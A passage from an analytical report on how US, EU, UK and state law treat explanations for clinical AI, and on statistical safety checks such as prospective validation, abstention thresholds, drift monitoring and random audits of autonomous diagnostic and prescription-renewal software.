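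The opaque model might not pass. The statute refers to the basis for "such recommendations", which suggests that a general description of the product is not enough. But the guidance lists AI techniques among the approaches a maker may summarise, and recommends giving adequate background information "regardless of the complexity of the software". None of the recommendations requires the maker to prove that an explanation is faithful.

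The guidance is not binding, and a maker who concludes that its software is exempt can sell it without submitting it to the FDA, so the agency may never see the reasons for the exemption. The FDA notes that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation, but this is a much weaker test than measuring how often users reject a wrong one. Trials that measured this found that clinicians often followed bad advice even when it came with an explanation.

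### What an autonomous device must prove

IDx-DR analyses images, so it could never have used the exemption. The FDA created a new category for it, retinal diagnostic software, as FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* records. Each product in the category must meet a set of special controls, which stand in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. The maker must supply:

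- Clinical data on sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values for each condition the device reports, with confidence intervals. The tests must reflect the expected conditions of use and measure how far results vary with the operator and the camera.
- Software documentation that rests on an analysis of possible hazards. It has to describe the algorithms fully and set out how the maker will manage component failures that could cause incorrect reports.
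- A training programme for operators, and a test of how the training affects their performance.
- A protocol that defines which technical changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.
- Labelling that summarises the device's performance, the patients in the study and the setting. It must warn that the result is only a screening diagnosis and that the patient needs to hear about follow-up care.

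None of these controls requires an explanation of individual results. The description of the algorithms covers the system in general, and even a complete description can leave the model opaque. The regulation also sets no minimum sensitivity and does not explicitly require separate results by sex, age or race. The FDA has to judge whether the evidence for each product is good enough.

For an assistive device, the maker must provide evidence of how the clinician and the software perform together. One category in the eCFR covers software that characterises lesions on scans while the clinician makes the diagnosis. The maker of such software must describe the tests and data used to assess whether the device "will improve reader performance", and has to show that readers perform better. An explanation could contribute to that result, but the maker does not have to show that the explanation is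 faithful.

The transparency principles that the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's MHRA published in June 2024 are not legally binding and apply to both autonomous and assistive devices. They recommend disclosing a device's logic only when it is available, so the maker of an opaque model can follow them without explaining any of its outputs.

Under American law, then, software must give reviewable reasons only if its maker wants it exempt from device regulation. Not requiring them of autonomous devices is defensible, because a trial that counts missed cases measures the danger to patients directly, and nobody is there to read an explanation. The exemption is harder to defend. It lets software reach patients without an FDA review of its performance because clinicians are supposed to catch the errors, but the evidence that they do is poor.

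### The federal rule on source attributes

For a short time, another federal rule gave hospitals information about predictive models that the FDA had not reviewed. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the electronic records software that hospitals need for some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, developers of certified software that offered a predictive tool had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). They included:

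- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and patients, and its known risks and limits
- its training data, how the developer validated it and how well it performed
- the plans for maintaining and monitoring it

Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools. Nonalgorithmic describes the rule as requiring vendors to explain their models, but the attributes described the system. A doctor could learn from them how a sepsis model had performed in tests, but not why it had raised an alarm for one patient.

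In December 2025 ONC proposed to withdraw these requirements as part of a larger deregulation that would have removed 34 of its 60 certification criteria. ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the proposal. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements for decision-support tools as they were.

The final rule, published on 28 October 2026 as ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), removes only 14 criteria. ONC backed away from many of its proposals but kept the one to end the requirements on source attributes and risk management. Those requirements end on 28 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information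 Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) adds that documentation and annual review duties for AI tools also end, and that the health department expects the whole rule to save more than $1.5 billion in regulatory costs.

ONC's reason for dropping the attributes was that developers reported that most clinical users did not engage with them. This is quite believable, since a nurse with an alert on the screen has no time to read about training data. But the information could still be useful to a hospital's informatics staff when they choose a product or decide how to test it. The reports of low use also came from the companies that had to produce the information.

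Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises providers to review their agreements because many capabilities will now depend on what the market expects. A large hospital group may have enough bargaining power to get this information, but a small rural hospital may not, and it is less likely to have staff who can test the model themselves.

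### European device law and the AI Act

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, like the FDA's special controls, is mainly about performance. A maker must provide clinical evidence that the product is safe and works as intended, and the product's software must be reliable and give repeatable results. The regulation does not give patients or doctors a general right to know the reasons for a particular output.

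The regulation sorts software by the harm that a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least in class IIa, so an independent organisation authorised to assess devices, called a notified body, must examine it before sale. The software is in class IIb if the decisions could cause serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

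The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems. A medical device with AI falls into this group if a notified body has to assess it, so most diagnostic software qualifies. Three articles are relevant to explanations:

| Article | What it requires | Kind of requirement | Does it reach medical devices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | A design and instructions that let users interpret outputs and use them properly | Information about the system | Yes |
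| 14 | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively | Human control | Yes |
| 86 | An explanation of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | Explanation of a single case | Only if the device also has a use on a separate list |

Under Article 13, the instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of patients. They must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output only "where applicable". An opaque model with good instructions could probably comply, as it could under the American principles.

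Article 14 doesn't seem to ban autonomous diagnosis. It requires that overseers can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. The oversight must suit the system's risk and degree of autonomy. A clinic might meet these requirements without having a clinician check each patient, by monitoring results, auditing a sample and keeping the power to switch the software off. Regulators or courts could still take a stricter view of a system whose mistakes can kill.

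Article 86 is the only one of the three that gives a person a right to an explanation, which the hospital, not the maker, must provide. It does not cover most diagnostic devices because it applies only to sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as the triage of emergency patients and decisions by public authorities on who is eligible for healthcare. A patient whom software triages in an emergency department may therefore have this right, but a patient whose retinal photograph software misreads does not.

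These duties do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, a law that simplifies the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk requirements, the National Law Review reported that month. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Article 86's start date is less clear because the article is outside the chapter on high-risk requirements but depends on that chapter's definition of high risk.

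Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act, which cover transparency and human oversight, may never apply directly to medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving devices to a part of the Act whose products are exempt from most of its direct requirements. Supporters argue that makers should not have to satisfy two overlapping laws. If the proposal passes, any equivalent duties would have to come from the device rules.

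### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions generally cover a decision that uses health data only if the patient explicitly consents or a law that serves a substantial public interest allows it, and either case requires safeguards for the patient.

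If such a decision takes place, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted these words in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court reached three conclusions that could matter for clinical AI:

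- The customer can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data.
- A complex formula, or a description of every step of the calculation, is not enough if the person can't understand it. It may be enough to tell them how far different personal data would have changed the result.
- If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the data protection authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

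This explanation covers a single decision, and the word "actually" comes close to legally requiring that it be faithful to the model. A heat map that looks sensible but does not reflect the model would arguably fall short. But the case was about credit, so applying it to diagnosis is an extrapolation. A credit score comes from facts such as income, which are easy to name and vary, whereas an image model may respond to a texture that nobody can put into words.

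The right also depends on whether the decision is solely automated. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the same court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, a hospital might not avoid Article 22 by having a nurse or doctor sign every result without checking it. If a radiologist examined the scan properly, the decision would not be solely automated, and the patient could not use Article 22 to demand the software's logic.

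### Britain's unfinished reform

In Great Britain, medical software still falls under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. They were written long before current AI and put much medical software in the lowest risk class, where makers largely certify their own products. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has long planned to move some of it into higher classes, which would require outside assessment.

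Like the other regulators, the MHRA addresses explanations mostly through guidance, including the joint principles of 2024. Its reform programme for software and AI also includes a project on interpretability called Project Glass Box. The agency runs AI Airlock too, in which companies test products with regulators to find out where existing rules don't fit. None of this gives patients a right to an explanation of a diagnosis.

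The first rules of the reform took effect in June 2025 and cover post-market surveillance, the collection of performance and incident data after a device is on sale. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission to recommend a framework for AI in healthcare. The agency has also proposed an easier route for devices that trusted foreign regulators, including the FDA, have already authorised. Under this route, Britain would rely largely on an assessment of how well an autonomous device from the United States performs, rather than of the reasons for its outputs.

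### State laws that require a human decision

Some American states require a person to make certain decisions, regardless of what can be proved or explained about the software. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide for a health insurer whether treatment is medically necessary. An insurer's AI may not deny, delay or modify care on the basis of medical necessity, and it may not rely only on data about groups of patients.

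Under SB 1120, the reviewer must also consider the patient's clinical history and the treating provider's recommendation. A doctor who refused claims in batches, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did, would have trouble meeting this requirement. But the law sets no minimum time for a review, so a regulator would need to see how long reviewers spent on each file. The law also lets the state inspect an insurer's algorithms, which makes such checks easier.

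Other states have applied the idea to treatment and diagnosis. In 2025, Illinois banned AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in mental health care. In Texas, SB 1188 lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it. Depending on what counts as review, the Texas law could limit the use of an autonomous retinal screening system even though the FDA has authorised it.

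These laws are based on the assumption that a human decision protects patients better than good test results for the software. That assumption makes sense for insurers, who save money when they refuse treatment. In screening, it could leave patients worse off if the alternative to unsupervised software is no examination at all.

### Duties to report harm

A maker must keep informing the regulator after its authorised device is sold. In the United States, it must normally report within 30 days of learning that the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the maker within ten working days, and serious injuries to the maker.

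Doctors' offices are exempt from this reporting duty, so a family doctor who learns that IDx-DR missed a patient's retinopathy can choose whether to report it. The maker must report only the cases it hears about. Makers of exempt decision-support software don't have to send the FDA device reports, even if they learn that their risk model contributed to a death, because the law does not count their products as devices.

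European makers have 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health, and two days for a serious threat to public health. The Medical Device Regulation also requires them to report a significant rise in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of benefits and risks. These reports could reveal faults that appear only across many patients, provided somebody recognises the individual errors. Britain's 2025 rules introduced similar deadlines.

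For medical devices, the only reporting duty the AI Act adds is to report breaches of fundamental rights. Its record-keeping rules may help investigators more, because high-risk systems will have to log events automatically, which could preserve evidence that reports to the FDA often lack. None of these reporting rules requires the maker to explain why the model produced a particular output, although investigating a serious incident may involve trying to find out.

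### One skin-lesion system under these rules

Suppose a company sells autonomous software that, like DERM, clears patients whose moles look harmless.

In the United States, the software is a device because it analyses an image. If no similar product is on sale, the maker would probably need a new device category, as IDx-DR did, and the FDA would choose the special controls. In the European Union, the software would probably be in class III or close to it, since a missed melanoma can be fatal. The table assumes that the FDA would set controls like those for IDx-DR and that the AI Act's duties for devices start in August 2028 as planned.

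| Recipient | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator or notified body | Clinical results with confidence intervals, a description of the algorithms, a hazard analysis, tests of operator training, a protocol for changes, later incident reports | Clinical evaluation, risk management file, technical documentation, surveillance plan, later incident reports; from 2028 also records on data, logging and human oversight |
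| Hospital | Instructions on taking photographs, a summary of performance and of the patients tested, warnings about limits and follow-up | Instructions, performance and warnings; from 2028 also guidance on interpreting outputs and overseeing the system |
| Patient | No general federal duty to give reasons; the labelling tells the clinic to advise follow-up care | A public summary of safety and performance if the device is in class III; information about the logic from the hospital if the decision is solely automated |

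In Britain, a maker needs certification for its product's class, instructions for the hospital and a post-market surveillance system. Health bodies can add their own conditions, as NICE did when it recommended DERM.

Almost everything in the table is proof of performance or information about the system. The exception is the European patient's right to learn about the system's logic. The hospital normally has to answer such a request, because it decides how to use the patient's data. But the hospital can't explain a model it has no access to, so before using the software, it should have a contract that requires the maker to help.

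For a photograph, the approach the Court of Justice suggested resembles a counterfactual image. The hospital could show the patient a slightly altered picture that the software would have classified as suspicious, and describe the difference. In DeGrave and colleagues' audit of skin cancer models, such pictures sometimes differed from the originals in the pinkness of the image as well as in the mole. A faithful explanation might therefore be that different lighting would have changed the result, which would give the patient a good reason to ask to see a dermatologist.

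## Safety evidence that does not depend on explanations

The FDA authorised IDx-DR after a trial that measured how often it made mistakes. The agency did not require explanations for individual results. Some philosophers and doctors think good test results make explanations unnecessary. Others think tests miss dangers that people can find only by understanding the model. This disagreement matters most for autonomous systems, because no clinician checks their results for problems the tests missed.

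### Whether tested accuracy is enough

Doctors already use treatments that nobody fully understands. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still unclear why lithium stabilises mood. The philosopher Alex John London argues from such examples that doctors should judge AI by careful tests of whether it works. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes him as calling a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to understand, more patients may get a wrong result.

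Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *The Human Body is a Black Box*, make a similar comparison with laboratory tests. Most doctors know a blood test's sensitivity and specificity but not how the laboratory produces the result, and they trust it because regulators check laboratories. The team built Sepsis Watch, a deep learning system that warns emergency staff at Duke University's hospital about sepsis. The team prioritized documentation and testing on local patients over interpretability, partly because even experts often disagree about which patients have sepsis. But Sepsis Watch is assistive, with a nurse who monitors the warnings and phones a doctor, who decides on treatment.

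The comparison with drugs has weaknesses. A pill contains the same molecule in every hospital, but a model's inputs vary with the camera, the staff and the patients. Blackman and Veerapen quote one critic's example of software for diabetic retinopathy that beat expert ophthalmologists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many of the photographs unusable. A maker can also update a model after its trial. In *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) argue for closer oversight of AI than of ordinary treatments because models can rely on spurious patterns and treat some groups of patients worse.

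Blackman and Veerapen reply that these are problems with the training data and the testing. A sensible explanation can still accompany a wrong result. A doctor can compare a patient with the people in the training data, as she would with the participants in a drug trial. This comparison works for facts such as age but not for differences that nobody recorded, such as the lighting or whether the patients in the training X-rays already had a chest drain.

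Readable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best readable one can't be more accurate than the best one overall. This is of limited use to a hospital, which has to choose among existing models. Rudin found that readable results can help developers correct their data and build a better model.

Hatherley and colleagues object that accuracy doesn't guarantee better health. Doctors may ignore software they don't understand, so a less accurate model that they trust could help more patients. This objection mainly concerns assistive systems, because no doctor interprets an autonomous system's output and could choose to ignore it. However, even a correct referral from an autonomous system doesn't help if the patient doesn't go.

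Supporters of explanations also say that patients need reasons in order to give consent or challenge a decision. Blackman and Veerapen answer that consent has only ever required knowing a treatment's risks and benefits, not how it works. Doctors treat many illnesses whose cause is unknown, and nobody considers the patient's consent invalid. A patient who wants to challenge a decision can question the doctor who used the software.

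That last answer isn't available for an autonomous system, and Blackman and Veerapen do not defend opaque models in that setting. But part of the patient's problem is having no one to ask. A clinic could offer a specialist's reading to anyone who wanted one, even if it didn't know how the software reached its result.

Cinà and colleagues point out that developers can both test a model and try to explain it. The practical question for an autonomous system is therefore how much evidence of safety tests and other checks can provide without explanations.

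### Prospective tests on new patients

In a prospective external validation, researchers lock the software and its threshold, then recruit new patients at sites that supplied none of the training data. Every participant, including those the software clears, also gets an independent examination.

That second examination is expensive, but researchers can't measure sensitivity without it. In the example of 1,000 people, 50 of whom have the disease, specialists who examined only the 140 with positive results would confirm 45 cases and never learn of the other five. Clinics that use an autonomous system usually send only patients with positive results to specialists, so they can't tell from their ordinary records how many patients with the disease it misses.

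A good trial can still give too much reassurance. The hospitals in the trial may share the clue that a model relies on, such as the chest drain. The trial may also include few sick people; the main study of AEYE-DS had 57. Cinà and colleagues add that trials often recruit unrepresentative patients and quickly become outdated. A trial also measures only how often the model errs, so the clinic needs other checks to find the patients it got wrong.

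### Abstention with a threshold

One such check is for the software to pass uncertain cases to a person. Suppose it gives each patient a probability p of disease, and a human reviewer would catch any case it passed on. It should then clear a patient only if:

p × harm of a missed case < cost of a review

If a hospital considers a missed melanoma 500 times as bad as an unnecessary review, the software should clear only patients whose probability of melanoma is below 1 in 500, or 0.2%.

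This works only if the probabilities are accurate. Of 1,000 patients who each get a probability of 0.2%, about two should have the disease. Neural networks are often overconfident, so developers need to check the probabilities against real diagnoses and adjust them.

A cautious threshold also leaves most of the work to people. In the Danish test of ChestLink, the software left more than nine in ten X-rays to radiologists. Even so, ten of the 130 it cleared were abnormal, partly because most patients in the study had abnormal X-rays.

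The most serious weakness is that a model can be confident and wrong. If it has learned to recognise pneumothorax by the chest drain used to treat it, it may classify an untreated patient as healthy with high confidence. It will then clear the patient, however well the hospital has chosen the confidence threshold.

Fixed rules avoid this problem for dangers that someone has anticipated. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the refill software to check the patient's prescription against Surescripts, an electronic prescription network. If the software finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it must pass the case to a physician, however high its confidence.

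Someone also has to respond to escalated cases in time. Legion Health, whose software renews psychiatric drugs in Utah, must escalate any sign of suicidality. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, urgent cases should reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours. If a business day has eight hours, that could mean three working days, far too long for a suicidal patient.

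### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A network trained on retinas will produce a probability for almost any picture, even a photograph of a shoe. Developers can add a detector that rejects inputs unlike the training data. One common method turns each image into a list of numbers, x, taken from the network's internal activity, and calculates how far the list is from the average for the training images:

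D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the average list, and Σ describes how much the numbers vary and which of them vary together. This lets the detector flag unusual combinations. A height of 190 cm and a weight of 50 kg are each unremarkable in an adult, but very few adults have both. The developer might set the limit so that 99% of ordinary images pass, and have the software send the rest to a person.

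Such a detector could catch a photograph from a faulty camera. It could also reject every photograph from a new camera, even if the new camera doesn't affect the diagnosis, much as the lighting in Thailand left many patients without a result.

The more dangerous mistakes involve inputs that look ordinary. An X-ray of a small, untreated pneumothorax resembles thousands of healthy ones, so the detector would probably not flag it. A refill chatbot has a similar problem when a patient forgets to mention a new drug, because nothing in the conversation is unusual.

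### Monitoring for drift

A model's accuracy can change after release because a clinic buys a new camera, sees different patients or installs an update. This is called drift. The easiest way to look for it is to track the share of positive results, since that requires no further examinations.

Suppose a clinic screens 500 people a month, 5% of whom have the disease, with software that has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. It should expect about 70 positive results a month. Chance alone will move this number up or down, with a standard deviation of about 8:

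√(500 × 0.14 × 0.86) ≈ 7.8

A common rule is to raise an alarm when the number of positives is more than three standard deviations from the expected number, which here means fewer than 47 or more than 93.

Suppose a camera fault lowers the sensitivity from 90% to 60%. The software now finds 15 of the 25 sick patients each month instead of 22 or 23. But it still raises about 47 false alarms, so the total number of patients flagged falls only from about 70 to 62. That is well within the normal range, so the clinic sees nothing wrong. Even if the clinic added up the results from month to month, the drop would take about ten months to stand out. By then the software would have missed about 100 sick patients, compared with 25 at the original sensitivity.

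To notice such a fault sooner, the clinic needs to find out the true diagnoses of a sample of the people it cleared, by having someone examine them or reread their tests.

### Random audits and Utah's thresholds

In a random audit, a clinician reviews cases chosen by chance. Because every case is equally likely to be picked, the sample gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate, including errors that the software did not flag and its makers did not expect.

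According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the agreement with Legion Health sets targets for how often physicians agree with the software. The rate must exceed 98% for the first 250 requests, which physicians review in advance, and 99% for the next 1,000, which they review afterwards.

Suppose the reviewers find no serious errors in n independent cases. If the true error rate were p, the chance of this happening would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

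(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A higher error rate would probably have produced at least one error in the sample.

Legion can meet its targets with some disagreements, however. The last column shows the bound if all the permitted disagreements were serious errors.

| Stage | Disagreements allowed | Upper bound with no serious errors | Upper bound if every disagreement was a serious error |
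|---|---|---|---|
| First 250 requests | 4 | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| Next 1,000 requests | 9 | 0.3% | 1.6% |

The last column is pessimistic, since many disagreements will be minor. But even a rate of 0.3% may be too high for some errors. At that rate, a service that renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year would make 300 serious errors. To show that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, physicians would have to review about 30,000 cases without finding a serious error.

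The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, that they resemble later ones, and that the software stays the same. Legion's targets count requests, and several could come from the same patient. Doctronic's proposal, which is part of its agreement with the state, includes using clinical outcomes to train the system further. After a major change, the earlier reviews are weaker evidence about the version in use.

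Doctronic's agreement lists the rate of agreement with physicians among its benchmarks but sets no minimum. In the first five months, Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of two physicians supported 97%. Both rates are below Legion's first target.

In the final phase, Doctronic's physicians will review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Suppose the service handles 2,000 renewals a month and makes serious errors in two of them. A 5% sample has only about a 10% chance of including at least one of those errors. Over a year, the chance of including at least one of the 24 errors rises to about 70%. The audit could eventually reveal a problem, but it would miss most of the affected patients.

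Doctronic also plans to have a language model review every conversation. This covers all patients cheaply, but the second model may miss the same problems as the first. The company could instead add extra human reviews of risky cases, such as patients who take many drugs, as long as it reported those results separately from the random sample.

### Why agreement with a physician does not rule out harm

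A physician who reviews a renewal usually has the same information as the software. Drug Topics (2026), a pharmacy news site, quotes a critic who points out that Doctronic's system can't measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. A physician reading the file can't measure it either. If the drug has stopped working and the patient has no symptoms, both may approve the renewal, and the audit will count this as agreement.

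Harm can also appear later. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) worried that patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Each renewal might look reasonable on its own, even though a doctor who examined the patient would have changed the drug long ago.

High agreement may mean only that most requests are easy. If 995 of every 1,000 requests are safe to renew, software that approved everything would agree with a perfect physician 99.5% of the time and pass both of Legion's targets, but it would also renew all five unsafe prescriptions. A better test would measure the share of unsafe requests the software caught, which is called its sensitivity.

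Disagreement doesn't always indicate harm. For example, one physician might want a blood test that another considers unnecessary. An agreement rate counts that difference the same as a missed warning sign of suicide, so the state would learn more if reviewers also graded how serious each error was.

If Doctronic learns that a renewal has harmed a patient, it must report the harm. But a patient who ends up in hospital may not tell the company, or may not connect the illness with the drug. To measure harm properly, someone would have to follow Doctronic's patients and compare them with similar people who renewed their prescriptions through a doctor.

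### What NICE wants to know about DERM

NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) gives the maker of DERM, a skin-lesion tool, three years to collect data while the NHS uses the software. The data must cover DERM used both autonomously and with a clinician's review, so NICE can see what difference the review makes.

NICE says it is essential to have evidence on how DERM affects care, compared with having dermatologists read the photographs remotely, and on how accurate DERM is for people with black or brown skin. The effects on care include the number of biopsies, appointments and discharged patients, the time to a diagnosis, and the share of lesions that DERM can assess.

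The plan suggests two study designs:

- Researchers can follow patients at services with and without DERM. Because nobody assigns the patients at random, the researchers have to adjust for differences between them.
- Researchers can compare the same service before and after it introduces DERM, leaving time for staff to learn to use it. Other changes over the same period could then affect the result.

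NICE's plan sets no pass mark, so Utah's targets are stricter in that respect. But Utah's targets measure only whether physicians approve of the software's decisions, while NICE asks what happens to patients and services. The plan also mentions national cancer records, which researchers could use to check whether any patient whom DERM cleared later had a melanoma. This check wouldn't depend on a reviewer's opinion, though some cancers might take longer than three years to appear.

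The company must also report which version it tested and how it will monitor the effect of updates. NICE can withdraw its guidance if the data is late or unlikely to settle the open questions. The plan doesn't call for DERM to explain its results. Its closest provision is a request, "ideally", for the reasons for any disagreement between DERM and current practice.

### What explanations add when nobody reviews the case

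Without a reviewer, an explanation can't stop a wrong result from reaching the patient unless the maker has programmed the software to act on it. People can still use explanations before release, after an incident or when a patient asks for a reason.

According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that explanations can help people understand a model in general, but not judge a single case. Cinà and colleagues reply that this problem mainly affects images, because a measurement such as blood glucose has a clear meaning. In an autonomous system, understanding the model in general matters more, since no clinician is judging single cases.

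#### Finding faults before release

Cinà and colleagues say that developers discard most models before testing because explanation methods show them to be clinically implausible. They give no figures, and one of them worked for Pacmed, a Dutch medical AI company, so the claim reflects experience in the field more than a measured result. If it is even partly right, using explanations keeps patients out of trials of unsafe models.

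London argues, in a passage that Blackman and Veerapen quote, that the pneumonia model which rated asthma as protective was not biased if its purpose was to predict deaths under standard care. In his view, the mistake would be to use its predictions to decide who needs that care. He is right, but the developers intended to use the model for such decisions, and they noticed the danger by reading a rule. A trial that let the model decide on admissions might also have revealed the danger, but only by putting asthmatic patients at risk.

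The other checks can therefore do only part of this job. Validation can expose a fault only if the testers include patients whom the fault affects, and an explanation can help them identify those patients.

#### Investigating an incident

An audit might find that the software wrongly cleared a patient, and a drift monitor might show that errors began in March. Neither can identify what in the photograph or the conversation caused the error, so the clinic can't tell which other patients to recall. It should recall everyone photographed under a new lamp if the lamp was the cause, but patients with similar lesions if the software misread a rare type.

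The substitutes can't do this by themselves. Investigators have to vary the input and rerun the same version of the software, or examine what happened inside it. Doctronic's agreement requires a log of every decision point, which would preserve much of what they need. The agreement also says the log makes the system's clinical reasoning traceable, but that is too optimistic if the log contains only a language model's stated reasons, which may not reflect how it reached its decisions.

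#### Answering patients

Much of what patients need to know doesn't require an explanation of the model. A clinic can tell them that no clinician will see the photograph, how often the software misses the disease in people like them, and how to get a human reading. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of two citizens' juries in which participants were less inclined to favor explanations over accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

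A right to human review helps only patients who have a reason to use it. Legion's patients can ask for a clinician at any time, but someone whose routine renewal is wrongly approved will probably collect the drug. A patient whose retinal disease the software missed will go home relieved. An explanation probably wouldn't help this patient much, because few people can judge whether a retinal photograph supports a negative result.

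Reasons are more useful when the patient knows the relevant facts. Suppose a refill service turns a patient down because it has recorded an allergy to the wrong drug. An error rate can't help this patient, and a second opinion based on the same record may repeat the mistake. If the service gives the actual reason, the patient can easily correct the mistake.
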